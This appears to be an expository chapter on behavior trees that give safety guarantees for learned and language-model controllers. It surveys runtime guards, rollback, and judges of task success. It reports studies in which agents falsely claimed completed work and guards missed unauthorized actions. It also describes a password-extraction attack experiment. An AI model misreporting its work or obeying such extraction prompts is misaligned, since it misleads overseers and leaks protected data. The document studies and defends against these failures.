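Every tick starts with the safety check. If it fails, the emergency controller acts, for instance by moving a robot away from the edge of a cliff. If the robot is safe but the time limit has passed, a model-based controller takes over. Engineers designed this controller from the equations of the system and proved that it reaches the goal. The learned controller acts only while the robot is safe and the time limit has not passed.

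### Why the tree stays safe

Sprague and Ögren treat the system's state as a point whose coordinates are numbers such as position and speed. Each tick moves the point. The obstacle region contains the states that must never occur. A subtree is safe if the state never enters the obstacle region after starting anywhere in a given initialization region. A subtree is finite-time successful if, from every starting state in some region of attraction, the state reaches the subtree's success region within a fixed time without leaving the region of attraction.

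The emergency subtree, made up of Safe? and the emergency controller, must meet a stronger condition called safeguarding with step length *d*. It must be safe and finite-time successful from every state in its initialization region, and that region must include every reachable state within distance *d* of its success region.

Suppose a robot that can stop instantly is moving along a line that ends at a cliff. The condition Safe? succeeds when the robot is at least 2 meters from the edge, and the emergency controller can drive it back from anywhere at least 1 meter from the edge. The emergency subtree is then safeguarding with a step length of 1 meter. A learned controller that moves the robot less than 1 meter per tick can take it out of the safe zone, but the robot will still be more than 1 meter from the edge at the next check, so the emergency controller can drive it back. A learned controller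 that could move 3 meters per tick could drive the robot over the edge between two safety checks.

The safety lemma generalizes this example. If the first child of a sequence is safeguarding with step length *d*, and the second child always moves the state by less than *d* in a tick, then the whole sequence is safe. The second child acts only when the state is in the first child's success region. If a tick moves the state out of that region, the state is still less than *d* away and so lies in the first child's initialization region. The first child then takes over, and its safety guarantee applies from that state. The step limit is the only condition on the second child, so it could be a neural network or a random number generator.

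### Why the tree also finishes

The first theorem adds conditions for reaching the goal. The emergency and model-based parts must be finite-time successful, the model-based and learned controllers must have the same success region, and TimeLeft? must fail permanently after a fixed time. The emergency subtree's success region must be exactly the goal and the states from which the model-based controller can reach it. The whole tree is then safe and reaches the goal in finite time.

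Safety follows from the lemma if we treat the model-based and learned parts together as the second child. The other half of the proof covers what happens after the learned controller's time limit, when only the other two controllers affect the state. The emergency controller brings the state into its success region within its own time limit. From there the model-based controller can reach the goal without leaving that region, so the emergency controller never interrupts it. The total time is at most the sum of the three controllers' time limits.

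Engineers will rarely get the two regions to match exactly, so a second theorem uses two thresholds. The emergency controller steps in when the state leaves a large region and hands back control only when the state reaches a smaller one, from which the model-based controller can finish. The gap between the thresholds serves the same purpose as Biggar and Shames's one-way operator, which lets a robot finish recharging before it returns to work. The large region may contain states from which the model-based controller can't reach the goal, but from those the state must leave the region within a finite time so that the emergency controller can step in.

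### The pendulum experiment

Sprague and Ögren tested the construction in simulation on a cart with a pole hanging from it. The controller has to swing the pole upright by moving the cart back and forth, and bring both to rest. For the learned controller, they calculated near-perfect maneuvers and trained a small network (three hidden layers of 50 nodes) to imitate them, using 354,918 pairs of a state and the best control for it. The network was unreliable near the upright position, so the learned leaf switched to the model-based controller there.

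The table compares the results with the calculated optimum. Impulse is the total force applied over time, and less is better.

| Controller | Time to finish (s) | Impulse (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 10.249 | 3.696 |
| Network | 10.253 | 3.734 |
| Model-based controller | 20.161 | 8.402 |
| Complete behavior tree | 14.785 | 4.479 |

The complete tree used 20% more impulse than the network but 47% less than the model-based controller. Sprague and Ögren do not say how many runs these figures represent, so they give only a rough estimate of the extra impulse the guarantee requires.

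The step length came from the physics of the cart. If the safe zone extends a distance *D* on either side of the center and the motor's greatest acceleration is *u*, the cart can reach a speed of at most 2√(*Du*) while crossing the zone from rest. In a tick of length Δt it therefore moves at most

d = 2√(Du) · Δt

This bound holds whatever the network does. The cart also needs room to brake, so the obstacle region has to start at least 2*D* beyond the strip where the emergency controller takes over.

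One demonstration uses a narrower safe zone than the proof does. The proof's zone extends more than 31 units on either side of the center, because the model-based controller may need that much room. In the simulated emergency, the emergency controller steps in at 4 units. With a zone that narrow, the emergency controller might keep interrupting the model-based controller, and the proof that the tree finishes no longer applies as written.

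### Adding a learned controller to a larger tree

*Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Sprague and Ögren, 2021) extended the theory to trees that act continuously instead of in steps. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) proved a more general theorem that also covers trees that cycle between activities, such as surveying and recharging. The method divides the state space into regions, draws an arrow wherever the state could pass from one to another, and merges regions on a common cycle into a single group. A region on no cycle is its own group. If the state always leaves each non-goal group within time *T*, it reaches a goal within *T* times the number of groups.

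An engineer can use this theorem to add a learned controller to one subtree of a tree that already has a proof. A Reduce Risk controller acts whenever the learned one gets close to a region that the old subtree could not have entered. The new subtree therefore has no exits that the old one lacked, so the rest of the proof still holds. In the version with ticks, two regions count as neighbors if the gap between them is no larger than the largest possible change in one tick, so that change must still be bounded.

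Control engineers have used a similar design, the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a verified fallback controller, and a module that switches between them. Zheng and colleagues propose building on it to protect physical systems that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models.

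### How far one tool call can move the state

The cart's motor limits how much can change in each step, but many of a language-model agent's tool calls have no comparable limit. Baheri and Wei (2026) point out in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent cannot take back a deleted database or a wired payment. The same is true of a message someone has read. Any of these actions can take the agent from an ordinary state to an unacceptable one in a single tick, without passing through a strip of states where an emergency controller could help.

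Waiting for the model also makes steps longer. A robot limited to 1 meter per second moves at most 10 centimeters in a 100-millisecond tick. If the whole tree waits five seconds for a reply, the robot can move 5 meters before the next safety check. This is another reason for the leaf to return Running while it waits.

A more basic objection is that a bounded step needs a measure of distance, and digital environments rarely have a useful one. The number of characters an edit changes, for example, is a poor measure of its effect. Changing one character in a configuration file can open a database to the public, while reformatting a program can change thousands of characters without affecting what it does.

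*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) measures distance to failure by outcomes instead of text. For a shopping agent that must leave its owner enough to live on, the distance is the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. This works for money and other quantities that run down gradually, but not for a password, which is either leaked or not. The safety monitor and fallback are trained by reinforcement learning. In simulated driving and shopping, they reliably kept language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy. However, they only approximate the controllers in the theory, so these results are not a proof.

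The lemma can also work without distance. It uses *d* only to ensure that the emergency controller still works from the first state outside the safe zone. An engineer can instead require directly that every permitted action, taken from any safe state, lead only to states the emergency controller can handle. The proof then works as before, but it requires a complete list of each action's possible results, as does the proof for an arbitrary leaf.

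Baheri and Wei's method shows what such a list can look like. They describe the agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it can write files, whether it is inside a protected directory and whether an irreversible call has already run. For each type of tool call, an engineer lists the situations that could follow, and logs of earlier runs provide estimates of how likely each one is. The method then calculates the risk backward from the end of the task. With *k* steps left, the risk in situation *s* is

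Vₖ(s) = maxₐ max_q Σ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here *a* ranges over the permitted actions, and *q* over the outcome probabilities consistent with the logs for that action. The sum runs over the possible next situations *s′*. The calculation assumes the worst permitted action and the worst plausible odds at every step. If the risk at the start is above a chosen limit, the method forbids more actions until the risk is within that limit. The resulting bound holds, with a stated confidence, for any language model used with the filter.

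Baheri and Wei ran seven controllers behind one such filter, six of them built on open-weights models, and had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. That record alone is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%. The calculated bound is stronger evidence, provided the list of outcomes is complete and the chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. If the rest of the history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of η at each step, the bound rises by up to *T*η/2 over *T* steps. With η = 0.01, that is up to 10 percentage points over 20 steps.

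*SafeMCP* (2026) creates a buffer like the strip before the cliff. An internal world model predicts the state that each tool call would produce and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. In a critical state, the system withdraws the tools that would lead to an unsafe one. The buffer is only as reliable as the world model's predictions.

### Recognizing danger and escaping from it

Safe? must depend on something that the tree can measure. The cart's sensors report its position, but an agent may have no direct evidence about the fact that matters. Suppose it wants to delete old files, which is safe only if a backup exists, and the logs look almost the same whether or not the backup succeeded. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for such cases:

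α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability of permitting the action when it is unsafe, β is the probability of refusing it when it is safe, and δ measures how well the available evidence distinguishes the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.1 and the check permits 95% of safe deletions, it must permit at least 85% of unsafe ones. This limit holds for any algorithm, so the agent needs better evidence, such as a test of the backup, or an action that is acceptable either way, such as moving the files to another folder.

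When a single tool call can cause harm, the check has to evaluate the proposed action as well as the current state. A language model can also propose another action after a refusal, which gives the check more chances to make a mistake. Wan and colleagues consider a check that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of ten unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For fifty proposals, it is 92%. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by having the check determine the permitted actions before the model chooses one. If none of those actions is unsafe, the model can't get an unsafe action accepted by retrying.

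Once the tree detects danger, it needs an emergency action that works. For many software agents, the natural choice is to stop and call a human, and Baheri and Wei assume that this is always possible and safe. Pandya and colleagues give a counterexample from driving, where an agent that refuses to steer as its car approaches an obstacle can cause a crash. Similarly, a software agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable, so its emergency controller has to complete the transfer or reverse it.

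### When no fixed controller can do the task

The guarantee of finishing comes entirely from the model-based controller. For a robot that has to cross a room, that controller can be an ordinary route planner. The coding agent has no equivalent, because no fixed program can repair every fault that might arise, so only the safety half of the theorem can apply to its tree.

The owner can get a weaker guarantee of finishing by widening the goal. Suppose the task counts as finished when the agent has either deployed a tested repair or left the old version running and notified a programmer. Fixed code can do the second, so with a time limit on EditCode the agent always finishes, although it may only notify a programmer.

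### Limiting each step

Engineers can sometimes restore the bounded step by changing what the agent's actions do:

| Setting | What limits one step | Emergency action | What remains irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Motor software caps the speed | Stop or back away | Damage from a dropped object |
| Purchases | The payment service caps spending | Block further purchases | Money already spent |
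| File edits | The agent changes only a copy | Discard the copy | Anything that has left the sandbox |
| Messages | An outbox holds them for a few minutes | Cancel them | Messages already delivered |

The robot case is closest to the original theorem, because the robot's speed limit applies whatever command the language model outputs. But the state has to include everything that matters. Opening a gripper is a small movement, but if the robot is holding a glass, there may be no emergency controller fast enough to catch it.

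A spending cap limits how far an account balance can fall in one tick. Suppose the balance must never fall below $1,000 and the payment service lets the agent spend at most $50 per tick. If Safe? requires a balance of at least $1,050, one tick of spending can't take it below $1,000. When the check fails, the emergency action blocks further purchases. The cap must apply to the total spent in a tick, because ten $50 purchases would take $500. Subscriptions and fees that continue after the block need a separate reserve.

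### Undoing actions

If code can undo an action, undoing it can serve as the emergency action. The requirement may have to change, because under the theorem, the state may not enter the obstacle region even briefly. An undo command can't guarantee that a file is never missing, but it may guarantee that no file is permanently lost.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Something must have recorded the complete earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They classified 536 tools that agents can call. In their draft labels, 31 of the 203 tools that change anything are restorable and 115 are irreversible. Sufi then used AI assistance to review a sample that included all 31 tools labeled restorable. Only 2 of the 148 tools rated in this review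 were labeled restorable. The labels are too uncertain for exact percentages, but exact restoration appears to be uncommon among these tools.

Even a successful undo can erase work that someone else has done in the meantime. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after another writer had changed it, the restore erased that writer's changes in all eight trials. A merge procedure kept those changes in the four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database was then identical to its starting state, so a check that only compared the two states would have passed.

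A rollback must also restore the agent's own record, or the model may continue as if the undone edit were still there. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always roll back this record by cutting off the text, but can roll back the outside world only in part. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the record and the environment together and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect them before giving approval. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered undoing effects on outside systems.

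*Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions. The coding agent can combine this with a sandbox. EditCode works on a copy that the tree can discard, and the only irreversible step is the release, which Deploy carries out after the tests and the reviewer's approval. Deploy could also release the new version to 1% of users first and withdraw it if errors increase. That limits how many people a bad release affects, but it can't undo its effects on users who have already run it.

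## Conditions judged by a language model or by an external check

A proof about the coding agent's tree can show that `Deploy` runs only after `TestsPassed?` and `Approved?` have returned Success, but not that either verdict was correct.

Suppose the designer replaces `TestsPassed?` with `RepairWorks?`, a leaf in which a language model reads the edited program and decides whether the fault is gone. The rules for a sequence are enough to prove

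G (Deploy acts → RepairWorks? returned Success on the same tick)

but the owner needs

G (Deploy acts → the repair works)

To prove that the repair works, the engineer needs a further premise, that it works whenever `RepairWorks?` returns Success. The engineer could prove a similar premise for the original tree because fixed code cleared the flag before every edit and set it after every test run. A language model could return Success or Failure in any state, so the checker immediately finds a counterexample where the model returns Success but the repair doesn't work. The engineer can still assume the premise, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as the model's judgment.

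A wrong verdict here is either a false pass, which releases a broken program, or a false alarm, which sends the agent back to edit a working one.

### Three sources of a verdict

A verdict can come from a measurement of the result, from the model that did the work, or from a second model that reads a record of it. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, compared all three on the same runs. Agents had 30 seconds to copy a file to a named storage site or delete one from every site of a live data service, where changes take time to spread between sites. Seven models did each task eight times. A program outside the agent's session measured the state every three seconds until the deadline, and its result served as the reference.

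| Source of the verdict | Missed copies accepted (of 23) | Completed copies not accepted (of 33) | Missed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| A second model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One measurement when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

In 20 of the 21 false reports about copies, the agent had looked at the service first. Six times it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five times it treated a successfully submitted transfer job as a delivered file. When the researchers gave the agents the exact condition and deadline, missed copies fell from 23 to 8, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

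The second model never accepted a task that had been missed, but it also accepted none of the 40 completed deletions, so a tree that relied on it would never continue past a deletion. A single measurement worked well for copies but badly for deletions, so a postcondition has to specify both what to measure and when.

Repeated measurement has no errors in this comparison because it defines the right answer, so a separate experiment tests it better. Orzechowski and colleagues counted a copying task as complete only after the outside program had confirmed it. The program confirmed 109 of 112 runs, some after a retry, and later measurements contradicted none of them. The other three runs ended with an explicit "unverified" result. The check compares only the file's size, so a file with the right size and the wrong contents would pass.

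### The model's own report

In ReAcTree, an agent node returns Success when its model generates "done", so the sequence node above it relies on the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such reports with database records in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 48% of the failed retail conversations. Such false claims made up about 6% of all the conversations.

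The share can be much higher on difficult tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) changes web environments to make tasks harder. Four of its six text-based agents ended at least 99% of the altered runs by declaring the task complete, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. One agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status.

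Coding agents make similar mistakes after doing much of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was meant to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. The tests were a real check, but they did not cover whether the pull request had been updated.

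Agents can also finish a task without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B met its goal in 399 simulated episodes and failed to report success in 201 of them. A tree that waited for the model's report would keep the node Running after the work was finished.

### A second model as judge

Several robot systems already use a second model to judge their conditions. In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning* (2025), Wake, Kanehira and colleagues had GPT-4o build a tree from a user's instructions and write its visual conditions in plain language, such as "cup contains liquid". While the robot runs, GPT-4o answers each condition yes or no from a camera image. It answered no for a cup with visible residue at the bottom, which may or may not be an error, because the condition doesn't specify how much liquid the user had in mind. The robot in *From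 Dialogue to Execution* repeats an action up to three times until the model accepts the result, and calls staff if it never does. If the model wrongly accepts a result, the retries end and the tree continues as if the action had worked.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts. The best judge reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Judges did well when the outcome was visible in an object's movement, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on physical contact. They tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and a false "success" is the more dangerous error in a postcondition.

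Training a judge on a particular robot can help considerably. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy for a judge on new attempts by a robot model that appeared in its training data. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, the judge ranked successes above failures 89% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained version of the same model (90%). Engineers therefore need to measure a judge's error rate again in each new setting.

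Results vary even more for software agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs of phone tasks. Judges selected on five benchmarks were 86% to 95% accurate on a sixth. These judges could see screenshots, but some of their errors involved changes that don't appear on the screen, such as a deleted database entry.

Advani obtained much worse results with judges that read customer-service transcripts to tell false successes from real ones. Even the best combination of model and prompt ranked a pair correctly only 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, but false successes contain it too. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 83%. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer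 ones may do better. Still, an agent's own description of its work is weak evidence for both a judge and a behavior tree.

### Dendron's password guard

Kelley's 2024 Dendron experiment is an early test of a language-model condition used as a guard. A Dendron condition node scores a fixed list of answers by joining the question to each answer and running the resulting texts through the model as a batch. The node always returns an answer from the list, but the wording of the answers can distort their scores. If the list contains "computer" but the model assigns a much higher probability to "PC", which isn't on the list, "computer" may score lower than a worse answer. Kelley recommends choosing the list carefully.

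In the experiment, an agent's instructions contain a password and tell it not to reveal it. The guarded version has this structure, with simplified names:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── AskingForSecret?   (language model)
│   └── Refuse
└── Answer                 (language model)
```

Kelley wrote six attack queries, such as a plain request for the password and a message from a supposed old friend who has forgotten it. GPT-4 produced 20 variations of each, 120 in all. Each of six small models answered them without a guard, then with itself as guard, and finally with MixTAO, the best of the six at recognizing attacks, as guard. The table gives the share of queries on which the agent kept the password secret.

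| Answering model | No guard | Same model as guard | MixTAO as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 41.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Starling | 71.7% | 95.8% | 100% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 23.3% | 97.5% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Instruct | 67.5% | 100% | 95.8% |
| MixTAO | 24.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Vicuna | 80.0% | 100% | 99.2% |

Adding a guard improved every result, but OpenHermes kept the password on 97.5% of queries with its own guard and only 55.8% with the supposedly better one. The better guard must have missed an attack in each of the 53 leaks. Because it reads only the query, it should have missed the same 53 attacks when MixTAO was answering. MixTAO kept the password on only 29 queries without a guard, so it should have leaked it at least 24 times with this one, but it did so only twice. Something other than the answering model may therefore have differed between the runs. Kelley leaves an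 explanation of the drop to future work.

The secrets-kept rate also does not measure false alarms, because every query in the test is an attack. A guard that always refused would score 100% but make the agent useless. Mistral kept every secret when it acted as its own guard, but in a separate test that included harmless prompts, it was little better than chance at telling them from attacks.

The rate also does not measure the guard's contribution alone. Vicuna kept the password secret on 96 of the 120 queries without any guard, so a guard could prevent at most 24 leaks. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that this problem is general, because a guarded system's refusals can come from the guard or from the model behind it, in proportions that can change greatly with the form of the attack.

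Kelley concludes that there is "strong evidence" that behavior trees can provide "safety guarantees" that an untuned model can't. The experiment is good evidence that a separate guard reduces leaks in these small models, but the tree guarantees only that `Answer` does not run if the guard has flagged the query. Even if 120 independent queries produced no leaks, a true leak rate of 2.5% would be plausible, and the experiment's queries are variations on only six. A real attacker would also look for wordings that the guard misses. A designer could guarantee that the model never reveals the password by leaving the password out of the instructions and having ordinary code check what users enter.

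### Newer guards on agents' actions

Guards built on larger models now decide which actions a deployed agent may take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that examines a coding agent's riskier tool calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. A fast check flags suspicious calls, and a slower one reasons about the flagged calls and decides whether to block them.

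The complete guard blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The fast check alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, so the designers accepted more misses to reduce interruptions. In most of the misses they examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize overwriting a branch's history.

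A guard that makes errors can still be much better than people approving requests out of habit. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the guard blocked 89%. This supports using the guard instead of habitual approval, but not the premise that every command it approves is safe. Anthropic writes that the feature "does not eliminate risk".

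In other tests, the rate varied widely with the guard and the cases. In *OSGuard* (2026), a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized 48% of unsafe computer actions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the best guard on public benchmarks fell from 91.0% accuracy there to 33.8% on newly written prompts.

### SharedKV-BT and external postconditions

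SharedKV-BT, which Wake and Wagle published in October 2026, lets the language model choose an action but not decide whether it worked. In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to put four objects into their bins. For each object, the tree goes through the nodes Acquire, Transport and Deposit. Acquire offers two kinds of grasp and a reset, while the other two offer one skill each. In the comparison version, every node offers all five skills, all four objects and all four destinations. Both versions use the same tree, retry limits and postconditions, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model makes the choices.

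| Result | Options for the current node only | All options at every node |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions in saved states before a grasp | 113 of 120 | 90 of 120 |
| Episodes with all four objects delivered | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The short menus improved only some parts of a decision. With all options available, the model always chose the right skill but chose the wrong object 30 times. With the short menus, it always chose the right object but missed seven states that called for a reset. The difference in completed episodes came from the next node, where the model with the long menu kept choosing to grasp again after a successful grasp instead of moving to the bin. The system rejected all 90 of these choices, so the robot did nothing out of order, but it never delivered all four objects. Wake and Wagle note that hiding the unsuitable options in the long menu would have the same effect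 as the short menus.

They also separated the effects of two gates. Stage gating allows only the current node's actions, and the postcondition gate ignores the model's claim to have finished until a measurement confirms it. They saved the model's scores in 15 states of a block-stacking task and replayed them under different rules, so any difference in the results came from the gates. With both gates, there were no errors. Without stage gating, the model chose "done" before grasping or placing the block in 10 states. With stage gating but no postcondition gate, the model's separate completion output ended the task too early in the same 10 states. The replay covers too few states to estimate how often such errors occur, but in a larger set of 120 episodes, the postcondition gate blocked seven of eight completion requests because the work was unfinished.

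### Why the order held but 12 episodes failed

The order of the steps is a safety property. Transport can't start until a measurement has confirmed the grasp, and Deposit can't start until another has confirmed the transport. A bad choice by the model or a slipping gripper can keep a postcondition false, but the tree then stays at the same node or fails, so the order still holds.

Delivering all four objects requires the model to choose a suitable skill and the skill to work before the retries run out. The tree guarantees neither, so 12 of the 30 episodes could fail without violating anything proved about the tree. Wake and Wagle don't break down the causes of those failures.

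The causes are clearer in a kitchen navigation test, where the robot had to visit five places in a fixed order. With the tree and the short menus, it took no step out of order and never stopped early because of a false claim, but it finished only one of ten episodes. In the other nine, the route planner failed on the way to the first place. Without the tree, the robot used the same method of scoring options, took 26 actions out of order and finished no episodes.

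A menu can also fail if it contains no suitable option. Wake and Wagle added an "abstain" option and tested it on 60 cases. The model abstained in 28 of the 30 cases where every other option was wrong, but it chose correctly in only 17 of the 30 where one of the other options was right. Its scores rank the available options but don't reliably show whether any of them is good enough.

### What an external check can miss

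Some of these postconditions read the simulator's internal state, which gives the exact position of every object, but a real robot has only its sensors. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) examines episodes that a simulated robot's own check had wrongly recorded as successes. Joint positions revealed almost all of these errors when the robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, but only some when it inserted a peg. A camera-based detector found most of the remaining peg-insertion errors, but a postcondition that relies on such a detector again has an error rate.

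An accurate measurement can also cover too little. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) rechecked customer-service tasks that had counted an agent as successful if it reached the required final state. When success also required following the proper procedure, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. A postcondition on the final state can't detect a skipped identity check or a false statement to the customer. A tree can cover the identity check by making it a separate step with its own recorded result, but detecting the false statement requires judging what the text means.

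### Tasks with no measurable postcondition

Suppose a leaf summarizes a report, and the tree may publish the summary only if it is faithful to the source. No sensor or database records whether the summary is faithful, and even people disagree about it. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two adjudicators reviewed summaries on which earlier human labels and language models had conflicted, and agreed with each other 83% to 87% of the time.

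An engineer can still measure how often a judge agrees with people. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared language-model judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Depending on the dataset, the best judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, and the weakest judge disagreed on up to 29%. These figures can help in choosing a judge, but some of the disagreements may be the annotator's errors.

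Ordinary code can check parts of the requirement, such as whether every quotation and number in the summary also appears in the source. This check catches invented figures, but it would pass a summary that assigns a real figure to the wrong year.

The owner can also replace the requirement with one that code can check, such as approval of the summary by a named reviewer. If the approval is tied to the exact text, as in L3M's build files, the tree can guarantee that nobody changes the summary between approval and publication, but not that the reviewer compared it with the source.

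## Success probabilities for trees with random leaves

SharedKV-BT delivered all four objects in 18 of 30 episodes. Success rates like this have to come from measurement, because they can't be derived from what has been proved about the tree. An engineer who knows how often each leaf succeeds can use probability theory to calculate the success rate of the whole tree, but only if they also know how the leaves' results depend on one another.

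### Combining the leaves' probabilities

Because a sequence needs every child to succeed and a fallback needs only one, Colledanchise and Ögren give these formulas for independent children with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

P(sequence) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

P(fallback) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Long sequences need very reliable steps. If 100 steps each succeed independently 99% of the time, all of them succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that probability to reach 90%, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

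Retries solve this problem if each try is independent of the last. With one retry per failed step, a step succeeds with probability 0.9999 and the whole sequence with probability 99%. But if half of the failures happen because the step is impossible for this agent, a second try can't fix those, and the sequence succeeds only about 60% of the time. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) applies the retry formula to language-model agents and adds that cost and time limits usually keep the number of retries small.

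The two formulas also assume that the tree tries each action only once. Colledanchise and Ögren point out that the formulas don't cover a robot that picks up an item, drops it halfway and picks it up again.

### The search example as a Markov chain

To include time as well, Colledanchise and Ögren define stochastic behavior trees, in which each leaf has a probability of success and average times to succeed and to fail. They convert each inner node into a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. Each state records which of the node's children have succeeded, failed or not finished.

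In their main example, a robot has to find an object and pick it up. A fallback searches the floor, then the drawers, then a closet:

| Place | Probability that the robot searches there | Probability of finding the object there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drawers | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Closet | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.028 |

The search therefore succeeds with probability 0.888. A second fallback tries to grasp the object with one hand, which works 10% of the time, and then, if that fails, with two hands, which works 50% of the time. The grasp succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The task needs both a search and a grasp, so it succeeds with probability 0.888 × 0.55, or about 49%.

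The chain also gives the task's average duration, which is 169 seconds when it succeeds and 223 seconds when it fails. If the robot starts with the drawers instead of the floor, its chance of finishing within 100 seconds rises from about 20% to about 30%, but its chance of eventually finishing stays the same. Colledanchise and Ögren checked the calculation against about 80,000 simulated runs, and the two agreed to within 0.18%. The simulated leaves followed the assumed probabilities, so the agreement confirms the mathematics but does not test whether a real robot behaves this way.

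Once the method has computed a node's success probability and average times, it treats the node as a single leaf and continues up the tree. This works only if a leaf that has finished keeps returning the same result until its parent finishes. A condition that succeeds and then fails because an object has slipped away violates that assumption.

The probabilities can also be estimated without trying each action many times. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (Stuede, Lerche et al., 2021) applies the method to a robot that can't open doors and has to find someone to help. The robot counts passersby with a laser scanner and estimates how often people appear at each place on its map. If they appear at rate μ, the probability that someone comes within time t is 1 − e^(−μt). If one person appears every two minutes on average, for example, a three-minute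 wait succeeds about 78% of the time. The robot compares trees that combine waiting and searching in different ways, and runs the one most likely to succeed within a time limit. In a week-long comparison of 588 test runs, this method found people more often and in less time than other search methods.

### Why another try helps less than the formula predicts

A language model's attempts at the same task usually aren't independent of one another, whereas people who walk past a door arrive more or less independently.

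Suppose EditCode repairs a faulty program on 70% of first tries, and the tests recognize every correct repair. If tries were independent, three of them would succeed with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%. But the same 70% could also arise because the model can never solve 20% of the tasks and solves the others 87.5% of the time. Three tries then succeed with probability

0.8 × (1 − 0.125³) = 79.8%

and no number of tries can raise this above 80%. The random draws from the model may be perfectly independent in both cases. The attempts are correlated because they share a task, a prompt and whatever the model doesn't know. At temperature 0 the problem is worse, because an unchanged prompt often brings back the same wrong answer.

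*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 audit tasks, in which an agent examines financial records and fills in a spreadsheet. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every grading criterion in 69% of attempts.

| Outcome | Predicted if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three attempts passes | 97% | 82% |
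| At least one of eight attempts passes | 99.99% | 87% |
| All eight attempts pass | 5% | 44% |

When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the fallback formula overestimates the benefit of retrying, and the sequence formula underestimates the chance that every step succeeds.

An engineer can avoid both errors by running each task several times, applying the formulas to each task separately, and averaging the results. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states the remaining assumption that attempts are independent once the task and the agent's configuration are fixed.

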